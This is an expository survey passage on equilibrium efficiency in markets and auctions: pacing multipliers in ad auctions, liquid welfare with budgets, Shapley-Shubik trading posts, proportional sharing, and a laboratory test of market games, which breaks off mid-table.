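In their slides for *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism*, Lucier, Babaioff and colleagues describe the result as an approximate first welfare theorem that needs no large-market or regularity assumptions. It guarantees a quarter of the maximum welfare when buyers report their demand strategically, even if there are only two buyers, whereas the original theorem guarantees full efficiency if they report honestly.

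Earlier work looked for conditions under which the loss disappears. Roberts and Postlewaite showed in 1976 that the incentive to misreport demand shrinks towards zero as one adds more copies of every participant and every good. Jackson and Manelli later proved that, under some regularity conditions, equilibria of large markets come close to the competitive outcome.

The two-unit example shows why such conditions matter. Two copies of that market have four units, two large buyers and two small ones. If everyone bids honestly, the price is 6. A large buyer who bids for one unit fewer no longer lowers the price, because one small buyer still loses with a bid of 6. Honest bidding is now an equilibrium, and it is efficient.

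But it is still an equilibrium for every large buyer to ask for one unit. Supply then matches reported demand and the price is 0. If any large buyer asked for a second unit, the price would rise to 6 and their gain would fall from 10 to 8. This is true for any number of copies, so welfare can stay at 80% of the optimum however large the market gets.

A little uncertainty about supply breaks this equilibrium. Suppose there are at least two copies of the market, and supply is equally likely to be one unit short, exact or one unit over. If supply is short, the price is already 6, so asking for a second unit raises a large buyer's gain by 4. If supply is exact, asking for it lowers the gain by 2. If there is a spare unit, the second unit is free and raises the gain by 10. The average change is +4, so large buyers ask for a second unit.

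*Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* (2015) turns this into a general condition. Suppose no buyer wants more than k items, and removing any k + 1 items from supply would raise prices by at most (k + 1)ε. A buyer who switches to honest reporting then faces prices at most (k + 1)ε higher than before, so they can buy their best set at close to the current prices. The proof of the first welfare theorem assumes buyers can do this at exactly the current prices, so it still works with a small error.

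## Advertisers who scale all their bids by one number

An online advertiser may take part in millions of auctions a day. Each time someone loads a page with space for an ad, an auction decides within milliseconds whose ad appears, so nobody can work out a separate best bid for each one. Advertising platforms can predict clicks and sales, and so estimate what each view is worth to an advertiser. Software then multiplies every estimate by the same number, called the pacing multiplier, and bids the result. With a multiplier of 0.6, it bids 6 cents for a view worth 10 cents and 1.2 cents for a view worth 2 cents.

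Display ads now sell mostly by first-price auction. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google's exchange switched in September 2019. If advertisers' values add up across views and they bid separately on each, both pure and mixed equilibria of these auctions are efficient, but they may not be when each advertiser scales all its bids by a single multiplier.

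### One more item raises every price

*Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, by Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, treats the choice of multiplier as a game. Several bidders compete in many first-price auctions at once, and everyone knows everyone's values. Bidder i values item j at vᵢⱼ, picks a multiplier αᵢ between 0 and 1, and bids αᵢvᵢⱼ on every item. Nobody has a budget. Since bidders pay the fraction αᵢ of the value of whatever they win, their utility is

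(1 − αᵢ) × total value of the items won.

As a bidder raises its multiplier from 0, it wins each item once the multiplier passes the highest rival bid on that item divided by the bidder's own value for it. Each further item adds value, but winning it takes a higher multiplier, which shrinks the factor 1 − αᵢ on everything the bidder has already won.

Suppose Alice values items A and B at 1 each. Nobody else wants A, but two rivals each value B at 0.60 and bid that much. With a multiplier of 0, Alice gets A for free and gains 1. To win B, she needs a multiplier just above 0.60, but then she also pays about 0.60 for A and gains only about 2 × 0.40 = 0.80. So she lets a rival win B, and welfare is 1.60 instead of 2. If she could bid separately on each item, she would bid 0 on A and just over 0.60 on B, and gain about 1.40.

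The proof that pure equilibria are efficient relies on exactly this kind of bid.

### A market with no pure equilibrium

A single multiplier can also prevent a pure equilibrium from existing, even with two bidders and two items:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Bidder 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

With separate bids, it is an efficient pure equilibrium for both to bid 0.50 on A and 0.30 on B, with ties on B going to bidder 1. With one multiplier each, every way of dividing the items gives somebody a reason to change:

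- If bidder 2 wins both items, bidder 1 gains nothing. Bidder 2 bids at most 0.30 on B, so bidder 1 could win B with a multiplier just above 0.30 and gain almost 0.70.
- If bidder 1 wins both, bidder 2 will outbid bidder 1 on A unless bidder 1's multiplier is 1. But a multiplier of 1 earns bidder 1 nothing, and one just above 0.30 would win B at a profit.
- If bidder 2 wins A and bidder 1 wins B, each wants to lower their multiplier as far as possible. Bidder 1 can keep B with 0.3 times bidder 2's multiplier, and bidder 2 can keep A by matching bidder 1's. Both can be at their minimum only if both multipliers are 0, and then bidder 1 could take both items for almost nothing.

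The remaining division can't occur with positive bids, because any multiplier that wins A for bidder 1 also wins B.

If the bidders keep responding to each other, their multipliers cycle. Competition for A pushes both up to about 0.42. Above that, bidder 1 does better by giving up A and cutting its multiplier to about 0.13, just enough to keep B. Bidder 2 can then cut its multiplier to about 0.13 too, which lowers the price of A enough that bidder 1 wants it again.

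Approximate equilibria don't solve the problem here, although they do when a tie-breaking rule is the only obstacle. Whatever multipliers the two bidders choose, one of them can gain more than 0.08 by changing theirs. Adding copies of the two items multiplies this gain, because each bidder still has only one multiplier for all the copies. With 100 items, one of the bidders can always gain more than 4. Deciding whether a market has a pure equilibrium, even an approximate one, is NP-complete, but fast algorithms exist if either the number of bidders or the number of items is fixed.

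### A loss that no equilibrium avoids

Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian prove that when pure equilibria exist, the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both exactly e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. Even the best equilibrium can therefore reach only about 63% of the optimum.

The smoothness argument shows that the loss can't be larger. If values are additive, the alternative bid in that argument multiplies all of a buyer's values by the same random number. A bidder limited to a single multiplier can also make this bid, so the proof still works.

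To see that the loss can be this large, turn the ten units of the uniform-price example into ten separate items. The large bidder still values each at 1, and nobody else wants four of them. Each of the other six has two rivals of its own, who value it at slightly more than one of the small buyers did, from 1/5 up to 3/5, and bid their full values. A multiplier of 0 gives the large bidder a gain of 4. Winning k of the contested items as well takes a multiplier of slightly more than k/(4 + k), so the gain is slightly less than

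(4 + k) × (1 − k/(4 + k)) = 4.

The large bidder gives up all six, and welfare is again 6.62 instead of 10.

A bidder who values every item equally and scales all its bids by one multiplier pays the same price for everything it wins, as in a uniform-price auction. It therefore has the same reason to reduce its demand as a bidder in that auction.

The uniform-price auction has some efficient equilibria, but this market has none. If the large bidder won a contested item for less than its value to the two rivals, one of them would outbid it. The large bidder would therefore have to pay at least that value, which would leave it with less than 4 in total. So welfare is the same in every pure equilibrium. As the market grows, with about 1.72 contested items for every free one, welfare falls towards 63% of the optimum. With separate bids, the large bidder would win all ten items and welfare would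 be optimal.

### Pacing as a market equilibrium

Most research on pacing addresses a different question. In *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets*, Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues (2018) use the same multipliers, but only to keep bidders within their budgets. They let tied bidders share a good, which makes sense when a good consists of thousands of ad views. In a first-price pacing equilibrium, the highest scaled bids win, nobody overspends, every good with a positive price sells out, and any bidder with money left over has a multiplier of 1.

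Such an equilibrium always exists, and its multipliers are unique. Suppose two lists of multipliers each keep everyone within budget. If each bidder takes the higher of their two multipliers, nobody bids less than in either list. With ties settled suitably, each bidder then wins no more than in the list their own multiplier came from, and so stays within budget. Therefore, among all the lists that keep everyone within budget, one gives every bidder their highest multiplier. In that list, nobody with money left has a multiplier below 1, because a lower multiplier could still be raised.

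The result is a market equilibrium in the sense of the first welfare theorem, with budgets added. A bidder with a multiplier of 0.5 pays 50 cents for each dollar of value won. That bidder can't get a better deal on any other good, because its price is at least the bidder's own bid. So all bidders are already spending their money in the best way at these prices.

But it isn't a Nash equilibrium. If the bidders in the market without a pure equilibrium have ample budgets, both get a multiplier of 1. The prices are 0.50 for A and 1 for B, and welfare is as high as possible. Bidder 1 pays the full value of everything it wins and gains nothing, but it could gain almost 0.70 by lowering its multiplier to just above 0.30. In the market view, bidders take prices as fixed, so they don't consider doing this.

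Conitzer and colleagues defend the market view by arguing that real advertisers don't behave fully strategically. In their simulations on synthetic data, the gain from misreporting shrank quickly as more bidders competed for each good. An advertiser with few rivals may still gain from misreporting.

Afiouni and Kroer (2026) show in *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* that pacing equilibria also exist and are unique in a broad class of auctions that choose the allocation with the highest total bid and charge bidders what they bid. But when the goods are ranked advertising slots, a pacing equilibrium may not be a market equilibrium. With second-price auctions, pacing equilibria always exist, but *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017) shows that one market can have several with different outcomes. Later work found that computing even an approximate one is hard in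 general.

### Liquid welfare

Budgets also change how to measure efficiency. Suppose Carol values an item at 100 but can pay only 1, and Dan values it at 2 and can pay 2. Dan wins by bidding just over 1, so welfare is 2, while the optimum is 100. If Carol valued the item at a million, the optimum would be half a million times the welfare achieved, although nobody's bid would change. No auction that relies on payments can reveal how much Carol values the item beyond her budget.

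Researchers therefore use liquid welfare, which Dobzinski and Paes Leme introduced in 2014. It counts each bidder's value only up to their budget:

liquid welfare = Σ min(value received, budget).

This is also the most a seller could collect for the allocation. Carol now counts for 1 and Dan for 2, so Dan should win. If outcomes are random, the definition most papers use caps each bidder's average value.

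An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows how much ordinary welfare and liquid welfare can differ. A bidder with a budget of 1 values a good at 100 and buys all of it at a price of 1. Then a second bidder arrives with the same budget and a value of 2 for the good. The price rises to 2 and each buys half. Ordinary welfare falls from 100 to 51, while liquid welfare rises from 1 to 2, the maximum with both bidders present.

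### Bidders with return targets

Many advertisers tell their software to win as much value as possible while keeping total spending below a set fraction of that value. Researchers call such a bidder a value maximiser and the limit a return target. Rescaling the values turns every target into the same rule, that a bidder can't pay more in total than its items are worth. Liquid welfare is then the sum of the rescaled values.

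With separate bids, a value maximiser can use a bargain on one item to overpay for another. Suppose Alice values A at 1 and B at 0.01, and Bob values only B, at 1. Nobody competes for A, so Alice gets it for free. She then bids 1.01 on B and wins it, paying 1.01 in total for items worth 1.01 to her. To win B, Bob would have to pay more than 1.01 for an item he values at 1, which would violate his target. Welfare is 1.01, but it would be 2 if Bob had B.

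This example nearly reaches the worst case. Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth proved in 2023 that the price of anarchy of first-price auctions with value maximisers is 2 (50%) for pure equilibria. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2022) shows that it is still 2 when bids are random. If some bidders maximise value and others maximise value minus payments, it rises to about 2.188 (46%), which is worse than with either kind alone.

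A single multiplier removes this loss. If Alice bids more than B is worth to her, she also pays more than A is worth to her, which breaks her target. A multiplier of 1 always meets the target and wins more than any lower one, so everyone can bid their full values, and each item goes to whoever values it most. Deng, Mao and colleagues conclude in *Autobidder's Dilemma* that more sophisticated bidding software can make auctions less efficient.

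So the effect of a single multiplier depends on what bidders want. The figures below are for pure and mixed equilibria of first-price auctions with additive values and no budgets.

| Bidders maximise | Separate bids | One multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Value minus payments | 1 (100%) | 1.58 (63%) |
| Value, within a return target | 2 (50%) | 1 (100%) |

In second-price auctions, requiring value maximisers to use one multiplier does not guarantee an efficient equilibrium. Alice can multiply her values by 101 and bid 101 on A and 1.01 on B. She gets A for free and pays Bob's bid of 1 for B, so she meets her target and Bob still can't win B. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta showed in 2019 that the price of anarchy is 2 here as well.

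*Smoothness Meets Autobidding* studies bidders who each maximise value minus σ times their payments, where σ ranges from 0 for a value maximiser to 1 for a bidder who cares fully about money. For coarse correlated equilibria and XOS valuations, the price of anarchy is at most 2 if no bidder's σ exceeds 0.79. This bound rises to 2.188 as the largest σ approaches 1.

A seller who can predict values can reduce the loss by setting minimum prices. If each item's minimum price is at least a fraction η of its highest value, and every item sells, the bound for value maximisers with additive values falls to 2 − η. For bidders who maximise value minus payments, it falls to e/(e − 1 + η). With η = 0.5, these bounds guarantee 67% and 82% of the optimum. The second formula is the same as the one for a single item when two close rivals keep the price above a floor, because a minimum price has the same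 effect.

### Budgets

Budgets can make equilibria inefficient even when bidders maximise value minus payments and can bid separately on each item. Suppose Alice has a budget of 1 and values A at 1 and B at 10. Bob has plenty of money but wants only B, which he values at 1. In one equilibrium, Alice gets A for free and wins B in a tie with Bob at a bid of 1. Her budget caps her liquid value at 1 and Bob gets nothing, so liquid welfare is 1. It would be 2 if Alice got only A and Bob got B. The price of anarchy for liquid welfare is therefore at least 2, even for pure equilibria.

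This example also shows a weakness of liquid welfare. The equilibrium gives B to the person who values it at 10 rather than the one who values it at 1, and ordinary welfare is at its maximum of 11. Liquid welfare is only half its optimum, though, because it excludes Alice's value above her budget.

In *Optimal type-dependent liquid welfare guarantees for autobidding agents with budgets*, Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2026) found the exact worst case for first-price auctions with XOS valuations. They convert bidders with budgets into bidders without budgets, then apply a version of the smoothness argument. For bidders who maximise value minus payments, the price of anarchy of coarse correlated equilibria is 2.188 (46%).

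Kroll and colleagues extend this to most of the common auctions, with bidders who must stay within their budgets on average. Their results below are for coarse correlated equilibria, and the figures for starred auctions assume no overbidding.

| Auction | Without budgets | With budgets |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, XOS valuations | 1.58 (63%) | 2.188 (46%) |
| First-price, one multiplier, additive values | 1.58 (63%) | 2.188 (46%) |
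| First-price, subadditive valuations | 2 (50%) | 2.188 to 3 (46% to 33%) |
| All-pay, subadditive valuations | 2 (50%) | 3 (33%) |
| Identical units, winners pay their own bids | 1.58 (63%) | 2.188 (46%) |
| Identical units, uniform price* | 2.188 (46%) | 2.188 (46%) |
| Second-price, any valuations* | 2 (50%) | 2 (50%) |
| Advertising slots, generalised second-price* | 2.310 (43%) | 2.582 (39%) |

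Budgets make the worst case worse in auctions where winners pay their bids, but not in second-price or uniform-price auctions, where the worst case is just as bad without them. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* left open how much budgets add to the loss when each bidder has one multiplier, and the second row gives the answer. For that case, 2.188 is exact even for mixed equilibria.

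### A linear program for the worst case

A bidder with a budget may be unable to afford the alternative bid in a smoothness argument. Kroll and colleagues solve this by having the bidder make that bid only some of the time. Suppose a bidder has a budget of 3 and values the set they get in the best allocation at 12. They make the alternative bid with probability 1/4 and otherwise stay out. The bid costs at most 12 on average when they make it, so their expected payment is at most 3. Their expected gain also falls to a quarter, so the guarantee is in terms of the liquid value, 3, instead of 12.

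The proof then needs only four averages for each bidder i, whatever the equilibrium looks like in detail:

- Lᵢ is their liquid value in equilibrium.
- Vᵢ is their liquid value in the best allocation.
- Pᵢ is their payment in equilibrium.
- Cᵢ is the total of the highest rival bids on the items they get in the best allocation.

In a first-price auction, these numbers must satisfy a few simple inequalities. Nobody pays more than their liquid value, so Pᵢ ≤ Lᵢ. The Cᵢ add up to at most the total of the Pᵢ, because each item counts at most once and sells for at least the highest rival bid. Bidders whose average value reaches their budget already have the highest liquid value they can have, so Lᵢ ≥ Vᵢ. For everyone else, the alternative bid gives

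Lᵢ ≥ λVᵢ − μCᵢ + Pᵢ,

where λ and μ depend on how the alternative bid is chosen. Finding the smallest total of the Lᵢ for a given total of the Vᵢ is a linear program, and its solution limits the loss in every coarse correlated equilibrium.

We divide the last inequality by λ, isolate Vᵢ, and sum over all bidders. After we replace the Cᵢ with payments, a bidder who has reached their budget accounts for at most (1 + μ/λ)Lᵢ of the optimum, and any other bidder accounts for at most Lᵢ/λ, provided μ ≤ 1. The price of anarchy is therefore at most the larger of 1 + μ/λ and 1/λ.

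Bidders at their budgets have the extra 1 because they can account for two parts of the optimum, their own contribution and that of a bidder they keep out. In the example, Alice contributes 1 of liquid value, the most she can, but by spending her budget on B she keeps out Bob, who would have contributed another 1.

The random bid from the earlier proofs, which goes up to 63% of a bidder's value, has λ = 1 − 1/e and μ = 1. The two factors are then 2.58 and 1.58, and the bound is the larger one, 2.58. If the bid instead goes up to 84% of the value, with probability density 0.543/(1 − t) for a bid of t times the value, both factors equal 2.188, and so does the bound. Without budgets, the extra 1 applies to no bidder, and the original bid gives a bound of 1.58.

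For second-price auctions, the program also tracks the most each bidder could have paid given their bids. The no-overbidding assumption limits this amount to the bidder's liquid value.

These guarantees apply to bidders who maximise value minus payments. For value maximisers who use a single multiplier, Kroll and colleagues report that there is no loss without budgets, but that with budgets the loss can grow in proportion to the number of bidders.

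Real ad auctions also take place one after another, while budgets run down. In *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions*, Fikioris and Tardos (2025) assume that each buyer learns well enough to earn at least 1/γ of what the best single multiplier, used throughout, would have earned. In first-price auctions with additive values, the price of anarchy for liquid welfare is then at most γ + 1/2, plus a term that shrinks as γ grows.

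## Trading posts where traders choose only quantities

In the auctions above, only the buyers behave strategically, because the seller offers a fixed supply. In most markets, sellers also know that what they offer moves the price. Shapley's *Noncooperative General Exchange* (1974) described a game that treats buyers and sellers alike, and Shapley and Shubik's *Trade Using One Commodity as a Means of Payment* (1977) developed it. In games of this kind, called strategic market games, a fixed rule determines prices and trades from the traders' bids and offers.

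One good serves as money, and every other good has its own trading post. Sellers send units of the good to its post and buyers send money, all at the same time. The price is the total money divided by the total units, and everyone trades at that price. If buyers send 100 in money and sellers send 50 units, the price is 2. A buyer who sent 10 in money gets 5 units, and a seller who sent 5 units gets 10 in money.

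Traders at a trading post choose only how much money or goods to send, while in some other markets they also quote the prices they would accept. A buyer who sends more money raises the price of everything they buy there, and a seller who sends more goods lowers the price of everything they sell there. In separate first-price auctions, by contrast, the rivals' bids act as fixed prices, so a buyer can win one more item without paying more for the rest.

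### How much traders hold back

Suppose there are n identical buyers and n identical sellers. Buyers have plenty of money, and utility is quasi-linear. Write B for the total money at the post, Q for the total goods and p = B/Q for the price. A buyer who sends b gets bQ/B units. One more unit of money would buy 1/p units at the old price, but it also raises the price, so the buyer gains only (1/p)(1 − b/B) units. In equilibrium, these must be worth exactly the money they cost. If all buyers send the same amount, b/B is 1/n, so

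buyer's marginal value = p/(1 − 1/n).

In the same way, a seller who sends one more unit earns only p(1 − 1/n) from it, so

seller's marginal cost = p(1 − 1/n).

If traders took the price p as given, they would trade until the last unit's value and cost both equaled p. Here they stop while the last unit is still worth (n/(n − 1))² times its cost, or four times its cost with two traders on each side.

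To see how much this loses, suppose a buyer's marginal value is 1 − x after x units and a seller's marginal cost is x. Efficient trade is half a unit per pair. In equilibrium (1 − x)/x = (n/(n − 1))², so each pair trades

x = 1/(1 + (n/(n − 1))²).

The gains from trading x units are x − x², and the most a pair can gain is 1/4.

| Traders on each side | Price | Units per pair | Share of possible gains |
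|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 99% |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |

Both sides trade less to move the price in their favor, as a large buyer does in a uniform-price auction. For large n, the quantity traded falls short of the efficient amount by a fraction of about 1/n, but the gains from trade fall short by only about 1/n², because the missing trades are the least valuable ones.

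### Posts where nobody trades

There is always another equilibrium, in which nobody sends anything. A trader who sends goods or money when nobody else does gets nothing in return, so everyone may as well send nothing. Adding more traders doesn't remove this equilibrium.

With one buyer and one seller, the only equilibrium is no trade. The buyer gets everything the seller sends for any positive bid, so the buyer would always prefer to bid less.

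Even with several traders on each side, trade may be impossible in equilibrium. *On Taxation Policy in Strategic Bilateral Exchange* (Yebarth, 2025) describes an example by Cordella and Gabszewicz in which n traders each own an apple and n others each own a banana. Everyone values the other side's fruit at 1 and their own at β < 1, so they should swap everything. If they do, one apple buys one banana, but the last slice of an apple brings in only 1 − 1/n times its size in banana. Traders are therefore willing to offer everything only if β ≤ 1 − 1/n. If β is higher, the only equilibrium is no trade.

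With two traders on each side and β = 0.6, everyone therefore keeps their own fruit and gets a utility of 0.6 instead of 1. Adding a third trader to each side raises 1 − 1/n to 0.67, which is above β, so a full swap is an equilibrium. This equilibrium is efficient even though each trader can still affect the price.

A tax can also get people to trade. In a scheme by Gabszewicz and Grazzini that Yebarth reviews, the government takes a share of everyone's fruit before trading. It then gives the apples it collected to the banana owners and the bananas to the apple owners, in proportion to what they offered. With two traders on each side and a tax of 10%, each unit offered brings a bonus of 0.11 units of the other fruit. The last slice of an apple therefore gets its owner 0.50 + 0.11 = 0.61 times its size in banana, just enough to make offering it worthwhile when β is 0.6. Everyone offers their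 remaining 0.9, and each ends up with 0.9 of the other fruit from trade and 0.1 from the government. However, no trade is still an equilibrium.

### Buying and selling at the same time

Traders who hold both goods and money can send both to the same post. Amir, Sahi and colleagues (1990), in *A Strategic Market Game with Complete Markets*, note that this is called a wash sale on the stock market. A trader who sends one extra unit of the good, plus the money to buy it back at the going price, gets both back and leaves the price unchanged. But the post is now bigger, so everyone else has less influence on the price.

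In the market with two buyers and two sellers, suppose each trader also owns enough to make a wash sale of one unit and does so. When each buyer adds x units to their holdings, the other three traders send a total of 3 + 2x units of the good to the post. The factor 1 − 1/n, which was 1/2, becomes (3 + x)/(3 + 2x) for both buyers and sellers. Solving as before gives x ≈ 0.44, and the traders realise about 99% of the possible gains instead of 64%.

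Traders neither gain nor lose from wash sales, so they have no reason to make or avoid them. The game therefore has a range of equilibria, and their efficiency depends partly on how many wash sales traders make.

### From a few traders to very many

The loss in the worked example is typical when the number of traders is finite. Pradeep Dubey published the first formal results in 1980. *Inefficiency of smooth market mechanisms* (Dubey and Rogawski, 1990) shows that Nash equilibria tend to be inefficient for generic utility functions, roughly all but exceptional ones. The result covers any rule under which trades vary smoothly with what traders submit, including the Shapley-Shubik game. The apple and banana market, where utility is linear and everyone offers everything they have, is an exception.

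Busetto, Codognato and colleagues (2018), in *Existence and Optimality of Cournot-Nash Equilibria in a Bilateral Oligopoly with Atoms*, show when such exceptions occur in markets with two goods, where some traders are large and the others are negligibly small. Under some conditions on tastes, an equilibrium with trade is Pareto efficient if and only if its allocation is Walrasian, even though the large traders influence the price. In the apple and banana market, the full swap is the Walrasian allocation.

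If every trader is negligible, equilibria are Walrasian under fairly general conditions. Dubey, Mas-Colell and Shubik proved this in *Efficiency properties of strategies market games* (1980) for a continuum of traders, an idealised population in which no individual affects the total. They don't assume a particular pricing rule, but require two main properties:

- Anonymity means that traders' names don't matter to the market.
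- Aggregation means that a trader's net trade depends only on their own action and the average action of everyone.

The theorem also assumes some convexity, continuity and non-degeneracy. Roughly, a negligible trader can't change the average, and anonymity lets them get the same net trade as anyone else by copying that trader's action. All traders therefore choose from the same set of possible trades, as they would at common market prices. The trading post is anonymous, and its price depends only on the average amounts of money and goods. The remaining conditions have to exclude the empty post, where there is no price. The same paper shows that these two properties don't guarantee efficiency with finitely many traders.

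Equilibria can be inefficient even with many traders if the traders lack the money to buy what they want. In the Shapley-Shubik game, a farmer who owns only wheat and wants apples must send money to the apple post, but the money from selling the wheat arrives only after all the posts have closed.

One might hope to solve this by letting every good serve as money, with a post for each pair of goods. Amir and colleagues show that this doesn't always work, even with a continuum of traders. In their example, there are equal numbers of four types:

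- Apple owners have three apples each and mainly want bread.
- Bread owners have three loaves each and mainly want cheese.
- Cheese owners have three cheeses each and mainly want apples.
- Generalists have one of each and like all three equally.

In one equilibrium, apple owners give two apples for one loaf, bread owners give two loaves for one cheese, and cheese owners give two cheeses for one apple. The generalists take the other side of these trades and double their holdings. An apple owner could do far better by trading apples for cheese and then cheese for bread, since one apple buys two cheeses and two cheeses buy four loaves. But all the posts close at the same time, and an apple owner has no cheese to send. In the Walrasian equilibrium, the three goods have equal prices and each owner trades two units for two.

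Sahi and Yao (1989), in *The Non-Cooperative Equilibria of a Trading Economy with Complete Markets*, avoid such inconsistent prices by replacing the separate posts with one clearing house. Traders still choose how much of each good to offer for each other good, but the clearing house sets one price for each good. It sets these prices so that, for each good, the total value of what traders offer in exchange for it equals the total value of the amount on offer.

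Sahi and Yao prove that this game has an equilibrium with trade in which identical traders act alike, if at least two traders start with some of every good and have suitably smooth preferences. As the number of copies of every trader grows, these equilibria approach Walrasian equilibria. In 1989, they left open whether every Walrasian equilibrium is the limit of such a sequence.

### Sharing one good in proportion to bids

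When the supply at a trading post is fixed, only the buyers can hold back, and the welfare loss is bounded. With fixed supply, the trading-post rule is called proportional sharing or the Kelly mechanism, and network engineers use it to divide resources such as bandwidth. Each user submits one bid, pays it, and gets a share of the good equal to their share of the total bids. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (2004), Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that if extra amounts are worth less and less to each user, equilibrium welfare is at least 3/4 of the optimum, and the price of anarchy is 4/3.

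Scale the supply to 1, so that the total P of all the bids is also the price. The condition for a user with share xᵢ is the buyer's condition from before:

vᵢ′(xᵢ) × (1 − xᵢ) = P.

The larger a user's share, the further their marginal value is above the price. Suppose one large user values the good at 1 per unit and a crowd of tiny users value it at 0.50. The tiny users barely affect the price, so they bid until it reaches 0.50. The large user then stops at a share of 1/2, where 1 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.50. Welfare is 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75, while giving everything to the large user would yield 1. With ten small users instead of a crowd, welfare is 0.76.

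No other market does worse. The proof replaces each user's valuation with a straight line through zero that has the same slope as the valuation at the equilibrium share. The equilibrium stays the same, because it depends only on these slopes. Optimal welfare falls by no more than equilibrium welfare does, so the ratio of equilibrium welfare to optimal welfare cannot rise. It is therefore enough to check valuations that are straight lines through zero.

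Scale the steepest slope to 1 and let x be that user's share. Optimal welfare is then 1. The price is 1 − x, and everyone else with a positive share values the good at no less than the price, so equilibrium welfare is at least

x × 1 + (1 − x) × (1 − x) = 1 − x + x².

This is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

The guarantee is the same for networks in which users bid separately on each link. If supply can grow at a cost, *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005) shows that strategic users lose at most about 34% of the possible surplus (their total value minus the cost of supply). That result assumes suppliers don't behave strategically. No such guarantee exists when sellers also hold back, since with β = 0.6 and two traders on each side, all the gains from trade disappear.

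Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, improve on 75% by making shares more sensitive to bids. In their mechanism, shares are proportional to the bids raised to the power 1/α, where α is between 0 and 1, and everyone pays the same price per unit. The equilibrium is essentially unique, and its welfare is at least

(1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)²

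of the optimum. Setting α = 1 gives proportional sharing and 75%. With α = 0.25 the guarantee is 89%, and with α = 0.01 it is 99%.

This is because users hold back less. In proportional sharing, a user with half the good stops bidding for more when more of it is worth twice the price to them. With α = 0.01, the same user stops when more is worth only 1% above the price. But α can't be 0, because the mechanism then becomes a first-price auction in which the highest bidders split the good equally, and the price of anarchy jumps to n/2, where n is the number of users.

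Efficiency losses can be larger when users have budgets. *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017) shows that the price of anarchy of proportional sharing for liquid welfare is exactly 2 (50%), even with only two users. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) studies buyers who divide fixed budgets among several posts and have no use for leftover money. It measures welfare by a kind of geometric mean of the buyers' values instead of their sum. With linear valuations, the price of anarchy for this measure is between 1.445 (69%) and 2 (50%).

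### Random bids and private values

Shapley and Shubik considered only pure equilibria, and wrote in a footnote that mixed strategies had no plausible interpretation in their model. Bailey, Kozlovskaya and Ray (2025), in *A Difficulty in Characterising Mixed Nash Equilibria in a Strategic Market Game*, point out that Shapley had suggested studying mixed strategies a year before that footnote. They find that random bids matter much less in this model than in auctions.

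If each trader holds only one of the two goods, there are no mixed equilibria with trade. A buyer who sends b gets bQ/B units, which rises smoothly with b but at a decreasing rate. This holds for every amount the others might send, and so also on average. Exactly one bid therefore maximises the buyer's expected utility, and the buyer has no reason to randomise. In an auction, a slightly higher bid can turn a loss into a win, so this argument fails. The worked example with buyers and sellers therefore has no additional mixed equilibria. The same reasoning applies to proportional sharing of one good with known values, so the 75% guarantee also covers its mixed equilibria.

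If traders hold both goods and can make wash sales, however, a trader's expected utility can have more than one peak, so in principle a trader might be willing to randomise between peaks. Bailey and colleagues give an example of a trader whose rivals randomise between two bids. Two quite different strategies give this trader expected utilities of 2.0340 and 2.0309, but their average gives only 2.0296.

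Bailey and colleagues could settle only the case where one trader randomises between two bids, or where there are only two traders and both do so. Every such equilibrium is a mixture of pure equilibria with the same price and the same final holdings. For example, suppose two identical traders each send either one unit of both goods or two units of both goods. The price is 1 whichever they choose, and both get back what they sent. It remains open whether more elaborate mixed equilibria exist.

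Equilibria in which bids are correlated, or values are private, can waste more. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang, 2015) proves that proportional sharing has a price of anarchy of at most 2 for coarse correlated equilibria and for Bayes-Nash equilibria with independent values, so expected welfare is at least half the optimum. The bound holds for several goods if valuations are subadditive, and no simple mechanism has a better guarantee.

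The proof adapts the one for subadditive buyers in first-price auctions, where each buyer considers a random bid based on the distribution of the rivals' bids. In a trading post, that bid wins a share of each good instead of winning or losing whole items.

When values are private and not subadditive, the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large. Christodoulou and colleagues give an example with 100 links. One user's value is the smallest share they get of any link. The other user wants a single link, worth 0.10 to them, and the first user doesn't know which one. In equilibrium, the first user bids about 0.0008 on every link, and the second bids ten times as much on the one they want. The first user gets all of the other 99 links but only 1/11 of this one, so their value is 1/11. Expected welfare is 0.18, and the optimum is 1. With m links, the price of anarchy is at least √m/2. The same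 problem arises in the AND-OR game, where a buyer who needs a whole bundle can't tell which item the rival will bid on. If the first user knew which link was contested, they could bid more on that link alone, and the 75% guarantee would apply.

### A laboratory test

Theory leaves open whether people end up in the equilibrium where nobody trades, and whether their bids approach competitive levels as the market grows. *Competitive behavior in market games* (Duffy, Matros and Temzelides, 2011) tested both in nine sessions with 168 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Half the students started each round with 10 units of good x and 200 of good y and earned x²y points. The other half started with the reverse and earned xy² points. Each could send some of one good to the post in exchange for the other, or not trade. After 25 identical rounds, the students received the earnings from one randomly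 chosen round, at a dollar per 100,000 points.

In some sessions, each market had two students of each type, and the students changed groups every round. In others, each market had ten students of each type, who stayed together. The table shows how much of their plentiful good students would send in equilibrium, how much they would send if they took prices as given, and the average amount each type sent in the last five rounds.

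| Students of each type | Nash equilibrium with trade | Price-taking | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 130 | 94 and 99 |
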